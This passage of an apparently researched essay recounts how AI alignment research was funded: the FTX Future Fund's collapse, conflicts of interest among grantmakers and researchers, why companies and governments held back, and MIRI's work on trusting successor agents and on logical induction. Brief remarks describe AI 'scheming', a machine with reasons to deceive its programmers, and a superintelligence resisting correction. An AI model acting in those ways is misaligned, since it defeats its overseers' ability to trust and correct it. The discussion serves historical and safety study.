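Working from grant to grant was precarious. A grant of $25,000 runs out within a year in most places where alignment researchers live, and the chance of getting another varied a lot. In 2021 the fund accepted 19 percent of applications in one round and 54 percent in another. Independent researchers also had no supervisor and no colleagues nearby. More money wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. MATS accepted about 60 of 460 applicants in summer 2023, and the whole programme cost less than $1 million, so the limit was probably the number of experienced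 people who could mentor.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 and was large enough to compete with Open Philanthropy. Its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a well-known effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. At that pace it would have given more in a year than the roughly $46 million Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

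The fund rejected about 96 percent of applicants, but some of its grants were large. Ought, a nonprofit, received $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses AI. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for alignment theory. Smaller grants paid for a course in machine-learning safety and for a survey in which AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would outperform people.

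FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed the same month. Some grantees had probably not yet received everything the fund had promised them. Others had to return money they had received, because bankruptcy law lets creditors recover some of what a failed company paid out shortly before it collapsed. This applied to many donations made after 11 August. An organisation with savings could manage the repayment, but someone who had left a job and was living on a grant might already have spent the money on rent.

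For a few months, the Future Fund had made alignment researchers less dependent on one foundation. But having more donors does not always make funding more secure. Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook, Tallinn's from Skype, and Bankman-Fried's from cryptocurrency, which was also the source of MIRI's largest individual gifts. A bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies could hurt most of the field's donors at once.

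### Friends on both sides of a grant

Grantmakers and researchers often knew each other well. When Open Philanthropy explained its contribution to FLI's 2015 grant competition, it published a list of its connections to the people involved.

Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, helped run the competition and was one of the foundation's main contacts there. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the foundation's decision. Beckstead was still a research associate at FHI, and five of the applicants were or had been associated with it. Two proposals came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee, and two more came from MIRI. MIRI's former director, Luke Muehlhauser, was by then working for GiveWell, whose staff also ran Open Philanthropy at the time. MIRI's director at the time, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Another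 applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid adviser to the foundation.

Open Philanthropy had limited power to favour its friends in this case, because FLI's expert panel ranked the proposals. But its representatives concentrated on proposals near the cut-off, where a friendly opinion could have mattered most. FLI kept the rejected proposals private, so outsiders can't check whether applicants with connections were more likely to be funded.

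Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the usual defence, that such a small field was bound to have a tight social network. Friends also know things about each other that an application doesn't reveal. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". That is a reasonable argument for hiring acquaintances, but the practice doesn't help strangers with good ideas.

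Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the best evidence against simple favouritism. Although Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI, the foundation published its doubts about the institute's research and gave it a third of the annual sum it had considered. Personal trust may have mattered more later. The foundation's grants to MIRI kept growing after MIRI stopped publishing most of its results, which left grantmakers with little other evidence to use.

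The field grew, but these ties remained. Transformer reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its staff include people who used to work for AI companies and for Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called. Christiano's spouse is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such conflicts in good faith. Transformer published the criticism even though it has a conflict too, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

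### A closed research culture

If the same people fund, conduct and discuss the research, they may stop noticing assumptions they all share. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this possibility in *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an ethnography, or study of how a group lives and works. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to a notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked. They argued that several overlapping communities had merged into one, with its own values and its own ways of deciding what is true.

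They begin with an imaginary computer science student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, picks a career after debates on the movement's forums, and joins a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety research on the same forums. Although none of these steps is sinister, the student learns what the problem is, and later what counts as progress on it, from mostly the same people.

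Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group had a large influence on policy, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). To reduce the danger of a monoculture, that paper proposes rules under which researchers would publish their materials and report what happened when other people tried to find faults in their work, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Physicists also have jargon and care about reputation, and Ahmed and colleagues didn't examine other research communities in depth, so their study can't show that this one is more closed than the rest of science.

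Alignment researchers had an unusual attitude to publication. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some who worked outside universities why they didn't submit papers to machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. To join the Alignment Forum, even people with jobs in alignment had to win the trust of existing members, for example by writing good posts on LessWrong.

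Researchers had some good reasons to avoid conferences. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and many reviewers are so overworked that some hand the job to ChatGPT. On the forums, a writer could get detailed criticism within days. But the critics there were mostly people who already took the problem seriously, which can make weak evidence look stronger. Transformer cites a paper on "scheming", the idea that an AI system might secretly pursue its own goals. The paper compares scheming research to experiments of about 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to teach apes language read too much into the apes' behavior.

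Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, examined the donors' side by combining three studies of how effective altruists spend money on tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. For AI safety, they used 46 interviews from the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, some with people in neighbouring movements, and did 15 more for the paper.

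Donors who cared about tropical diseases mostly paid to distribute existing treatments and had little to do with the scientists who studied the diseases. Donors to AI safety found no established body of experts, so they set out to create one. Taillandier and colleagues trace Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority to its leaders' own intuition and to informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned about its dangers. The foundation then paid to train many of the people who would later be qualified to judge that decision, and its reviewers and grantees increasingly came from the same pool.

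The interviews suggest that people in this pool didn't all agree, though. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk faster than its ordinary members. A fellow at FHI hoped that the argument for putting the far future first was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Donor money evidently hadn't made AI safety an easy career choice for one computer science professor, who said he stayed away from it because he would stop getting funding and couldn't support as many students.

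Critics close to the movement were less comfortable. *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) is an essay by a critic who has written with Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It describes their field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and calls disagreement with the movement's core assumptions "rather exhausting". It also lists think tanks and news outlets that spread the movement's ideas, and argues that rigour and fairness suffered in the process. This is one participant's account. However, at least one of the field's main donors, Tallinn, had co-founded the centre that employed Kemp, himself a critic.

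In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 216 terms typical of one field or the other, then had a language model discard papers that weren't really about either, which left 6,442. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written together.

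In this co-authorship network, 83 percent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, somewhat less than the 21.5 percent found when the labels were assigned at random.

Their claim that a tiny elite connects the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure was still 53 percent when the labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration has nothing to do with the divide. They also classified 51 percent of the authors in the network as mixed, because their papers used terms from both fields. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) had already called the split a false binary that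 rests on stereotypes of each side.

This network doesn't show that donors caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller mention separate funding, conferences and departments as reasons for it, but they had no data on who paid for the papers. They also left out preprints, forum posts and everything before 2020, which excludes most of the work in the field's first two decades.

Researchers' training may matter as much as their funding. Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Those with a technical background collaborated less across disciplines and placed less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments. Most of the respondents worked at universities. Engineers who had never received money from effective altruists would probably show the same tendencies.

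### Did the money distort priorities?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on racial and gender bias in AI, made a harsher criticism less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that a small, mostly white and male movement was "driving the research agenda" in AI. In her view, it had started a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

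Two claims about the donors' money need different evidence. The first is that it pulled attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument, and cite Gebru for it. Talent, money and public attention are limited, so if they go to a catastrophe that may never happen, people rejected by a biased hiring program have to wait for help. The second claim is that a donor who pays for an institute at a famous university, or a symposium at a large conference, makes a subject look more important than scholars would otherwise have judged it.

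The donors' main answer is that they weren't choosing between alignment and algorithmic bias. If Open Philanthropy had given up on AI risk, the money would probably have gone to its other causes, such as global health, pandemics and farm animals. This argument is stronger for money than for researchers' time, since a doctoral student can write only one thesis. But AI ethics doesn't seem to have withered. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, although two of their twelve conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the ethics count.

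It is also hard to call the donors' priorities distorted without deciding how dangerous advanced AI is. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to give the subject higher priority because it thought academics had neglected it for bad reasons. Someone who agrees will think the foundation was correcting the field's priorities, whereas Gebru thinks it distorted them. Safety researchers also criticize AI ethics, saying its calls for justice and inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

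Gebru's other claim, about the race to build AI, doesn't depend on any of this. Even someone who thinks AI could kill everybody can object to donors who helped companies build it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was more than twice what MIRI received in four grants. It was small compared with what investors later put in, and OpenAI might well have managed without it. But of the "AI safety" grants, it is the most open to this objection, and the case against funding MIRI or CHAI is much weaker.

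The 2015 grants suggest that having few donors didn't narrow alignment research at first. Open Philanthropy helped pay for work ranging from economics to a Stanford project on systems that accurately estimate their own uncertainty. Two years later, the foundation had firmer views about which research it wanted, and its own staff chose which professors to fund.

A later example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In the 2020s it became very popular among people trained by MATS and similar programmes, and a small circle of donors paid for much of that training. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and blamed it on Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Researchers in language processing complained that the newcomers ignored their conferences and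 kept rediscovering their methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who know both groups, attributed the field's attraction to students' need for advisers, funders' need for people to fund, and free pizza.

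## Why did neither companies nor governments pay at first?

A few donors had so much influence over alignment research because hardly anyone else was paying for it, and it received almost no federal money. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) reports that philanthropy supplied up to 44 percent of the money for basic research at American universities in 2016. But those universities also had federal grants and many more donors. More than 7,000 funders each gave research institutions at least $1 million over a decade.

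Explanations come from people who were in the field at the time and from economists who looked back later, and some fit the facts better than others.

### Results that anyone could use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and its producer can't easily stop people from using it. A published theorem is an example. If a company paid mathematicians to work out how to build a machine that lets people switch it off, every rival could read the paper and use the method for free. Each company would therefore prefer to wait for another to pay.

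In 2002, three years before he founded FHI, Bostrom called reductions in existential risk global public goods that "may therefore be undersupplied by the market" (quoted by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *x risks are a tragedies of the commons*). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the idea to AI safety and asks how collective action could provide it without holding back poorer countries.

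But the public-good argument applies just as well to research that companies did fund. In the 2010s they published a great deal of ordinary machine-learning research, and their rivals used it. Publishing helped them recruit, and their own staff understood the new methods first. A new learning algorithm was as much a public good as an alignment theorem, so companies must have had some other reason to fund the algorithm and not the theorem.

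### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a company could spend $2 million on research that lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost the company $1 billion, its entire value, and society as a whole $100 billion. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives. Multiplying each loss by 0.001 gives the expected benefit of the research to the company and to society.

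| Who pays the $2m | Loss in a disaster | Expected benefit | Net result of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1bn | $1m | −$1m |
| A country that would bear a quarter of the damage | $25bn | $25m | +$23m |
| Society as a whole | $100bn | $100m | +$98m |

Society would gain fifty times what the research costs, but the company would lose money by paying for it. Economists call the harm that the company leaves out of its calculation an externality. A worse disaster widens this gap, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If society stood to lose $10 trillion, the company's expected benefit would still be $1 million. The company would lose money on the research even if it could keep the results secret, so the argument doesn't depend on research being a public good.

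According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell said that companies or individual researchers could gain billions of dollars from marginal improvements in AI algorithms. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as there had been with nuclear weapons. For a company with $2 million to spend, improving its algorithms would have been an obvious alternative to safety research.

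No company is likely to have done the calculation, though. Nobody in 2014 could have said whether $2 million of alignment research would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or not at all, and the whole field spent less than $2 million that year.

The same reasoning fails to explain why governments stayed away. In the example, a country breaks even if it would bear just 2 percent of the damage, so any large economy would gain by funding the research on its own. Later attempts to explain this in economic terms take future generations into account. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), governments as well as markets are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, partly because much of the loss from extinction would fall on people who haven't been born.

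But governments may have had reason to pay even without considering future generations. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* summarises a paper by the economist Charles Jones, who found that very large spending on AI risk would be justified even if only people now alive counted. If he is right, a government that cared only about its current voters should have paid, and its failure to do so had more to do with how public agencies choose research.

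### No product to improve

Companies usually pay for safety research when they have a product that might hurt someone. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), for example, Dietterich called safety a major concern in robotics because errors in code can make a robot behave erratically and dangerously. Alignment researchers, by contrast, were worried about machines nobody could build yet. As late as 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't think the risks applied to the AI systems of the day.

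Dietterich had worked on CALO, one of the more ambitious of those systems. DARPA funded this digital assistant, which learned from experience, in the 2000s. It could run for about a week before filling its disk drives. Some of its researchers went on to develop Apple's assistant, Siri. A company selling such a program had no use for a theory of how to stop a superintelligence from resisting correction.

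For much of the period, investors weren't keen on AI of any kind. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that an investment boom in the 1980s had collapsed by the early 1990s, and that many investors remained wary of a technology that still lacked commercial direction. Their wariness explains the lack of funding well up to about 2012, but less well in 2016, when investors were putting billions into AI start-ups but companies still spent very little on safety.

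Experts also disagreed about whether companies would ever want to build general AI. Dietterich saw much less economic incentive to automate tasks that people already did well. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), Mitchell, who chaired the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought researchers had few incentives to develop an AI that might threaten society. Russell correctly expected market pressure for more capable AI to keep growing. But a company that agreed with Dietterich and Mitchell had no reason to prepare for the dangers of general AI, because it didn't expect anyone to build it.

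### Researchers who doubted the problem

In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel on AI's long-term future. In an overview of AI risk, Karnofsky's staff quote a subgroup of the panel that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", in which machines would rapidly make themselves more and more intelligent. It also thought more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Russell summarized the panel's main conclusion as that such technology was too far off to worry about yet. Dietterich, a member, found the meeting interesting but said it had produced few concrete results.

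According to GiveWell's paraphrased notes, Mitchell thought the risks of advanced AI were "probably not a significant concern over the coming decades", with 20 to 40 years given as an example. He worried more about computer viruses, since criminals had clear reasons to write them and phones held many sensors and passwords. He still thought AI researchers should give AI risks at least a little thought. The attacks by AI models that Soares pointed to in 2026 came only twelve years later, so 20 years now looks too long.

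Dietterich had a more specific doubt. He saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement, MIRI's main scenario, was likely, and pointed out that learning systems such as CALO ran out of memory. He still wanted more safety research, and the next year he won one of FLI's grants.

Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why his colleagues weren't interested. For years the subject had been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community, most of whom had weak technical credentials. Some researchers took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most researchers were busy with more immediate problems, and nobody had a rigorous way to study this one. A workshop Russell ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", gave him the impression that most people in the field didn't want to think about the long-term effects of major advances.

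Russell answered the sceptics in an online debate about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a reply that Karnofsky's staff quote at length. He said many of them were attacking weak arguments about machines that become conscious and evil, when the real concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system can adjust *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective places no limit on them. A program that plans deliveries purely for speed, for example, takes no account of noise or fuel use. If people care about one of the neglected variables, the solution that scores best may be terrible for them. Russell said it was enough to argue convincingly that the chance of an AI catastrophe was more than infinitesimal, and he didn't claim to have proved that one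 would happen.

Steinhardt addressed the hope that general progress in AI would lead machines to acquire good goals. A system that has learned false facts will make wrong predictions, and it can detect its mistake from them. It may never get such a signal if it has learned the wrong values, because its predictions can all be correct while it pursues something nobody wants.

Even someone who accepted these replies could agree with Mitchell about timing and conclude that the most useful work would happen later, when researchers could see what advanced AI looked like. Karnofsky's staff called this possibility a substantial risk of funding the work early. But they noted that in a survey Bostrom helped run, many researchers had given a 10 percent chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

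Plenty of AI researchers were willing to do alignment research if somebody paid. When FLI offered money in 2015, about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, though some may have cared more about the money than the subject. Scepticism did more harm among the people who decided what to fund, because company research managers and public grant reviewers came from the same field as the sceptics. Scepticism is also the explanation for the companies' absence that is best supported by what participants said at the time.

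### Wanting independence

Some researchers have turned down company money. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems make decisions. She told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that society needs AI experts "who don't have a vested financial interest in its commercial success". She had turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million for her group, over 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status. The Future of Life Institute says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it accepts no donations from AI companies. FAR AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits its income from for-profit AI developers to 10 percent of its revenue.

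These examples are all recent, and people behaved differently in the early years, when FHI took money from a reinsurance company and several key alignment researchers left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI. When OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman offered jobs to ten leading AI researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, nine accepted. OpenAI's nonprofit mission mattered to them, but they were joining a laboratory that intended to build advanced AI itself. A wish for independence helps explain why some groups stayed outside companies once companies had money to offer, but not why companies offered so little before that.

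### When companies did pay

Companies later spent heavily on some alignment methods, above all on training models from people's judgements, because they made products more useful. One could conclude that the market never really failed and that donors paid for work companies would have funded anyway once they had something to sell.

In July 2017 the blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, asked Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, why anyone needed to support safety research for altruistic reasons when industry also wants learning systems to do what people intend. Amodei agreed that the best safety research was useful immediately. His own group had just trained systems by asking people which of two short video clips was better, a method that helps whenever programmers can recognize a good result but can't write it down as a formula. But he said companies would tend to invest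 too little in safety and transparency research because it was difficult and its benefits were more long-term than short-term. He also thought there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so a lot depended on what researchers happened to find interesting, which more money alone wouldn't have changed.

The objection weakens the public-good explanation most. Rivals could read about training from human judgements and copy it, but companies paid for it anyway because it improved their own products. The objection weakens the argument about harm to others only where customers and the public want the same thing, such as an assistant that follows instructions. Few customers would pay extra for protection against a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop. Companies started paying once they had something to sell, which supports the view that they had held back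 for lack of a product. The objection barely affects the evidence about scepticism and independence.

Donors, as well as the market, supported the early work. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, and it received about $137 million in donations in its first four years.

### What public agencies paid for

Governments fund plenty of research that has no product in sight, so the lack of a product doesn't explain why they didn't fund alignment. They did pay for work that bordered on it. By 2014 the US Air Force had a programme on how to test and verify autonomous systems, though Russell expected it to concentrate on the next generation of military craft and weapons. The military also funded "mixed autonomy" machines, which act alone most of the time but consult a person about difficult decisions. It did this to save on staff, because each drone needed several pilots and support staff at the time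 and the military wanted one pilot to control several drones. According to Dietterich, the main challenge was to make the machine recognise which decisions were difficult, a problem that an alignment researcher might also have chosen.

Some alignment researchers received public money for other projects, such as FHI's European grants, and Russell had a modest sum from DARPA. But Dietterich told GiveWell that funding agencies tended to care less about safety than about improving what AI systems could do. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that some government funders were interested in AI risk but seemed to be "under heavy constraints". He did not say what the constraints were.

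Russell's account suggests one reason for the lack of funding. Grant panels compare proposals partly by asking whether the applicants' methods have worked before, and research on AI risk had no agreed methods and few results. Dietterich thought grants would attract academics to safety but warned that proposals might be hard to evaluate.

AI safety research also spanned two directorates of the National Science Foundation (NSF), one that funded computer science and one that funded the social and behavioural sciences. Dietterich hoped that both would eventually support it together. Value learning, for example, requires a researcher to understand how people's choices relate to what they want, which is a question for psychologists and economists, and then to write an algorithm that uses the answer. A panel of only computer scientists or only psychologists might think that too much of such a proposal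 lay outside its field.

Russell proposed starting with a retreat of a week or two, where about a dozen researchers would work out a technical framework. They would then probably need a few years to publish it and get some useful results, after which DARPA or the NSF might pay for a full programme. He considered public funding before that point "conceivable but unlikely", which left several years of work for somebody else to fund. Donors could do this because they didn't need an established field before they gave money, and creating one was among their aims.

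### The first dedicated programme

The NSF's first programme devoted to the safety of machine-learning systems appears to be *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, announced on February 27, 2023, almost nine years after Russell's conversation with GiveWell. It offered $20 million over two years, with individual grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* mentions a year of negotiation, so the talks must have begun well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

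Alignment researchers would have recognised some of the ideas in the call for proposals. The failures it was meant to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes the CoastRunners boat's behaviour well. It invited work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models. It also excluded projects that would make systems safer only as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks, which made it harder for applicants to relabel ordinary research as safety work.

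But every applicant had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met that standard. An engineer can do this for a robot that must not hit anyone. It is much harder for a chatbot, and harder still for a researcher whose research problem is that nobody knows how to write the requirement down.

The NSF gave its first awards, worth $10.9 million, to 11 projects. Most were about self-driving cars, robots, power systems or other automatic control, much like the work on verification and robustness that public agencies already supported. Two dealt with generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois. Of these two, only the UCLA and Illinois project mentioned aligning AI systems with human values in its summary.

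## What did researchers outside companies work on?

Most winners of the NSF's awards worked on making existing machines safer, but the researchers whom donors had supported earlier mostly studied machines that nobody could build yet. They made simple mathematical models of these machines and looked for ways they would go wrong. The best-known programmes were MIRI's agent foundations and the work on value learning at Berkeley and Oxford.

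### Trusting a better reasoner

MIRI wanted an agent to be able to reason reliably about its future versions, even if they were far more intelligent than it was. It called this problem "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If a machine can improve itself, its designers can check only the early versions. After that, they depend on each version's judgement of the next, which will be able to do things that the version that made it can't foresee.

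Soares and Fallenstein chose this problem partly because people couldn't safely leave it to a later AI. A capable machine with poor vision could still help improve computer vision, but people couldn't trust a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers to work out how to remove those reasons.

MIRI defended its abstract work with an example from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game, because a chess move doesn't follow from the position the way a sum follows from its numbers. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but programmers needed the idea of a full search before they could say what their shortcuts approximated. MIRI wanted a similar description of ideal reasoning in general.

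It began with agents that act only on proof, like the self-updating program in Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Suppose such an agent checks its actions with proofs in a logical system T, and is thinking of building a faster successor that does the same. It can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows that T will contain a proof that each of the successor's actions is safe. This ought to be enough. However, the agent still has to get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 stands in the way:

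If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

Here ⊢ means "proves", and □φ is the statement that T proves φ. In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves φ. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that if it proves L, it proves φ. Now suppose T also proves that □φ implies φ. Then T proves that if it proves L, φ is true. That is what L states, so T proves L, and therefore proves φ.

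For the agent, φ is the claim that some action of its successor is safe. Löb's theorem means that the agent can trust the successor's proof of φ only if it can already prove φ itself. It would therefore have to foresee and check everything the successor might do, and then it would have little reason to build one. Gödel's result about consistency, which Fallenstein and Kumar's tower of logical systems was meant to get around, is the special case in which φ is a contradiction.

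MIRI's researchers found partial solutions. In one, each agent trusts successors that use a weaker proof system than its own, but an agent with the weakest system can't trust any successor. Soares and Fallenstein also showed that some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can prove certain facts about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) then showed that agents can prove these facts in one kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others. An agent in the real world would rarely be able to prove so much about its surroundings.

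Stuart Armstrong of FHI pointed out in 2013, however, that Löb's theorem, which is about proof, doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can be 99 percent sure of its successor without claiming to have proved anything. But nobody had a good theory of what it means to be 99 percent sure of a mathematical statement.

### Prices for theorems

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offered a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. The paper shows why ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about a digit of π that nobody has calculated. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a true one. An implied statement must be at least as likely as the one that implies it, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the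 digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Their solution treats beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner thinks a statement is 75 percent likely, anyone can buy or sell its shares at 75 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems as it proves them. A good reasoner should price a theorem highly long before its proof appears.

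Traders try to make money from the reasoner's mistakes. For example, a trader that can do some arithmetic buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents. It also sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, because it treats 98 cents as too high a price for something unproved. The trades cost it a net $2.47.

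Garrabrant and colleagues say a trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. They use this standard because one lucky trade doesn't show that the reasoner is irrational. For example, a reasoner might price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever while a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader never has more than about $50 at risk. From then on it pays 50 cents a day for a share worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

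Garrabrant and colleagues have to calculate the trader's wealth before most of the proofs are available, so they value its shares under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader can therefore profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. For example, suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove either alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. At least one of the two statements is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

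A market is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the computing time it needs to plan its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Without this restriction, the standard would be impossible to meet, since a trader with unlimited time could work out the truth of every provable statement and buy accordingly. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1930s that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. The logical inductor criterion is weaker than a ban on all such bets, because it allows those that are too hard for an efficient trader to keep finding.

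Under this condition, the price of every statement eventually settles, because if it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains in general why such markets learn. If an efficient method can spot a pattern in mathematics and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money, so the prices of a logical inductor must come to reflect it. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns this without running the program on every input. The inductor also combines two abilities that MIRI's earlier methods had only separately: learning from statistical patterns, such as those in the digits of π, and respecting logical relations between claims.

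Garrabrant and colleagues had to handle sentences about their own market price, such as one that means "my price in this market is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents or more it is false and everyone should sell. They avoided this paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price, so a trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between.

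"Logical Induction" uses the same trick to construct a logical inductor. For any smooth trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The algorithm merges many traders into one "supertrader", adds more traders each day, and sets prices that leave the supertrader with no profitable trade.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes much of its computing time and has no way of deciding which questions deserve attention. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that might take, so a user who looks up a price on a given day can't tell whether it is reliable yet.

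The result helped with MIRI's original question. A logical inductor learns from experience to trust the axioms it works from, even though it can't prove them consistent. It also trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is a kind of trust in a better-informed successor that Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. But a logical inductor only forms beliefs, and MIRI still needed an account of an agent that acts on them.

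### Where the trust problem stood in 2025

By then the researchers still working on it had largely given up on proof. In a forum thread titled *seeking collaborators*, one reported losing interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probabilistic agents looked strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some of these results. It examines when an agent has no wish to modify itself, using agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would be in. In one version, it chooses a plan for every possible situation at the start. The paper proves that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because,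 for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the first can't be better.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying" because a single calculation settles all the agent's choices in advance, so no version of the agent ever has to trust another. A more realistic agent decides what to do in each situation as it comes, but then it can fail to cooperate with itself. For example, it might have to press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and miss the $10. Demski and colleagues can show that this kind of agent will not modify itself if they assume that it never fails to cooperate with itself in this way, but they describe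 that assumption as "bold and unjustifiable". They also say that theorems of this kind need much more development before people can draw much practical advice from them.

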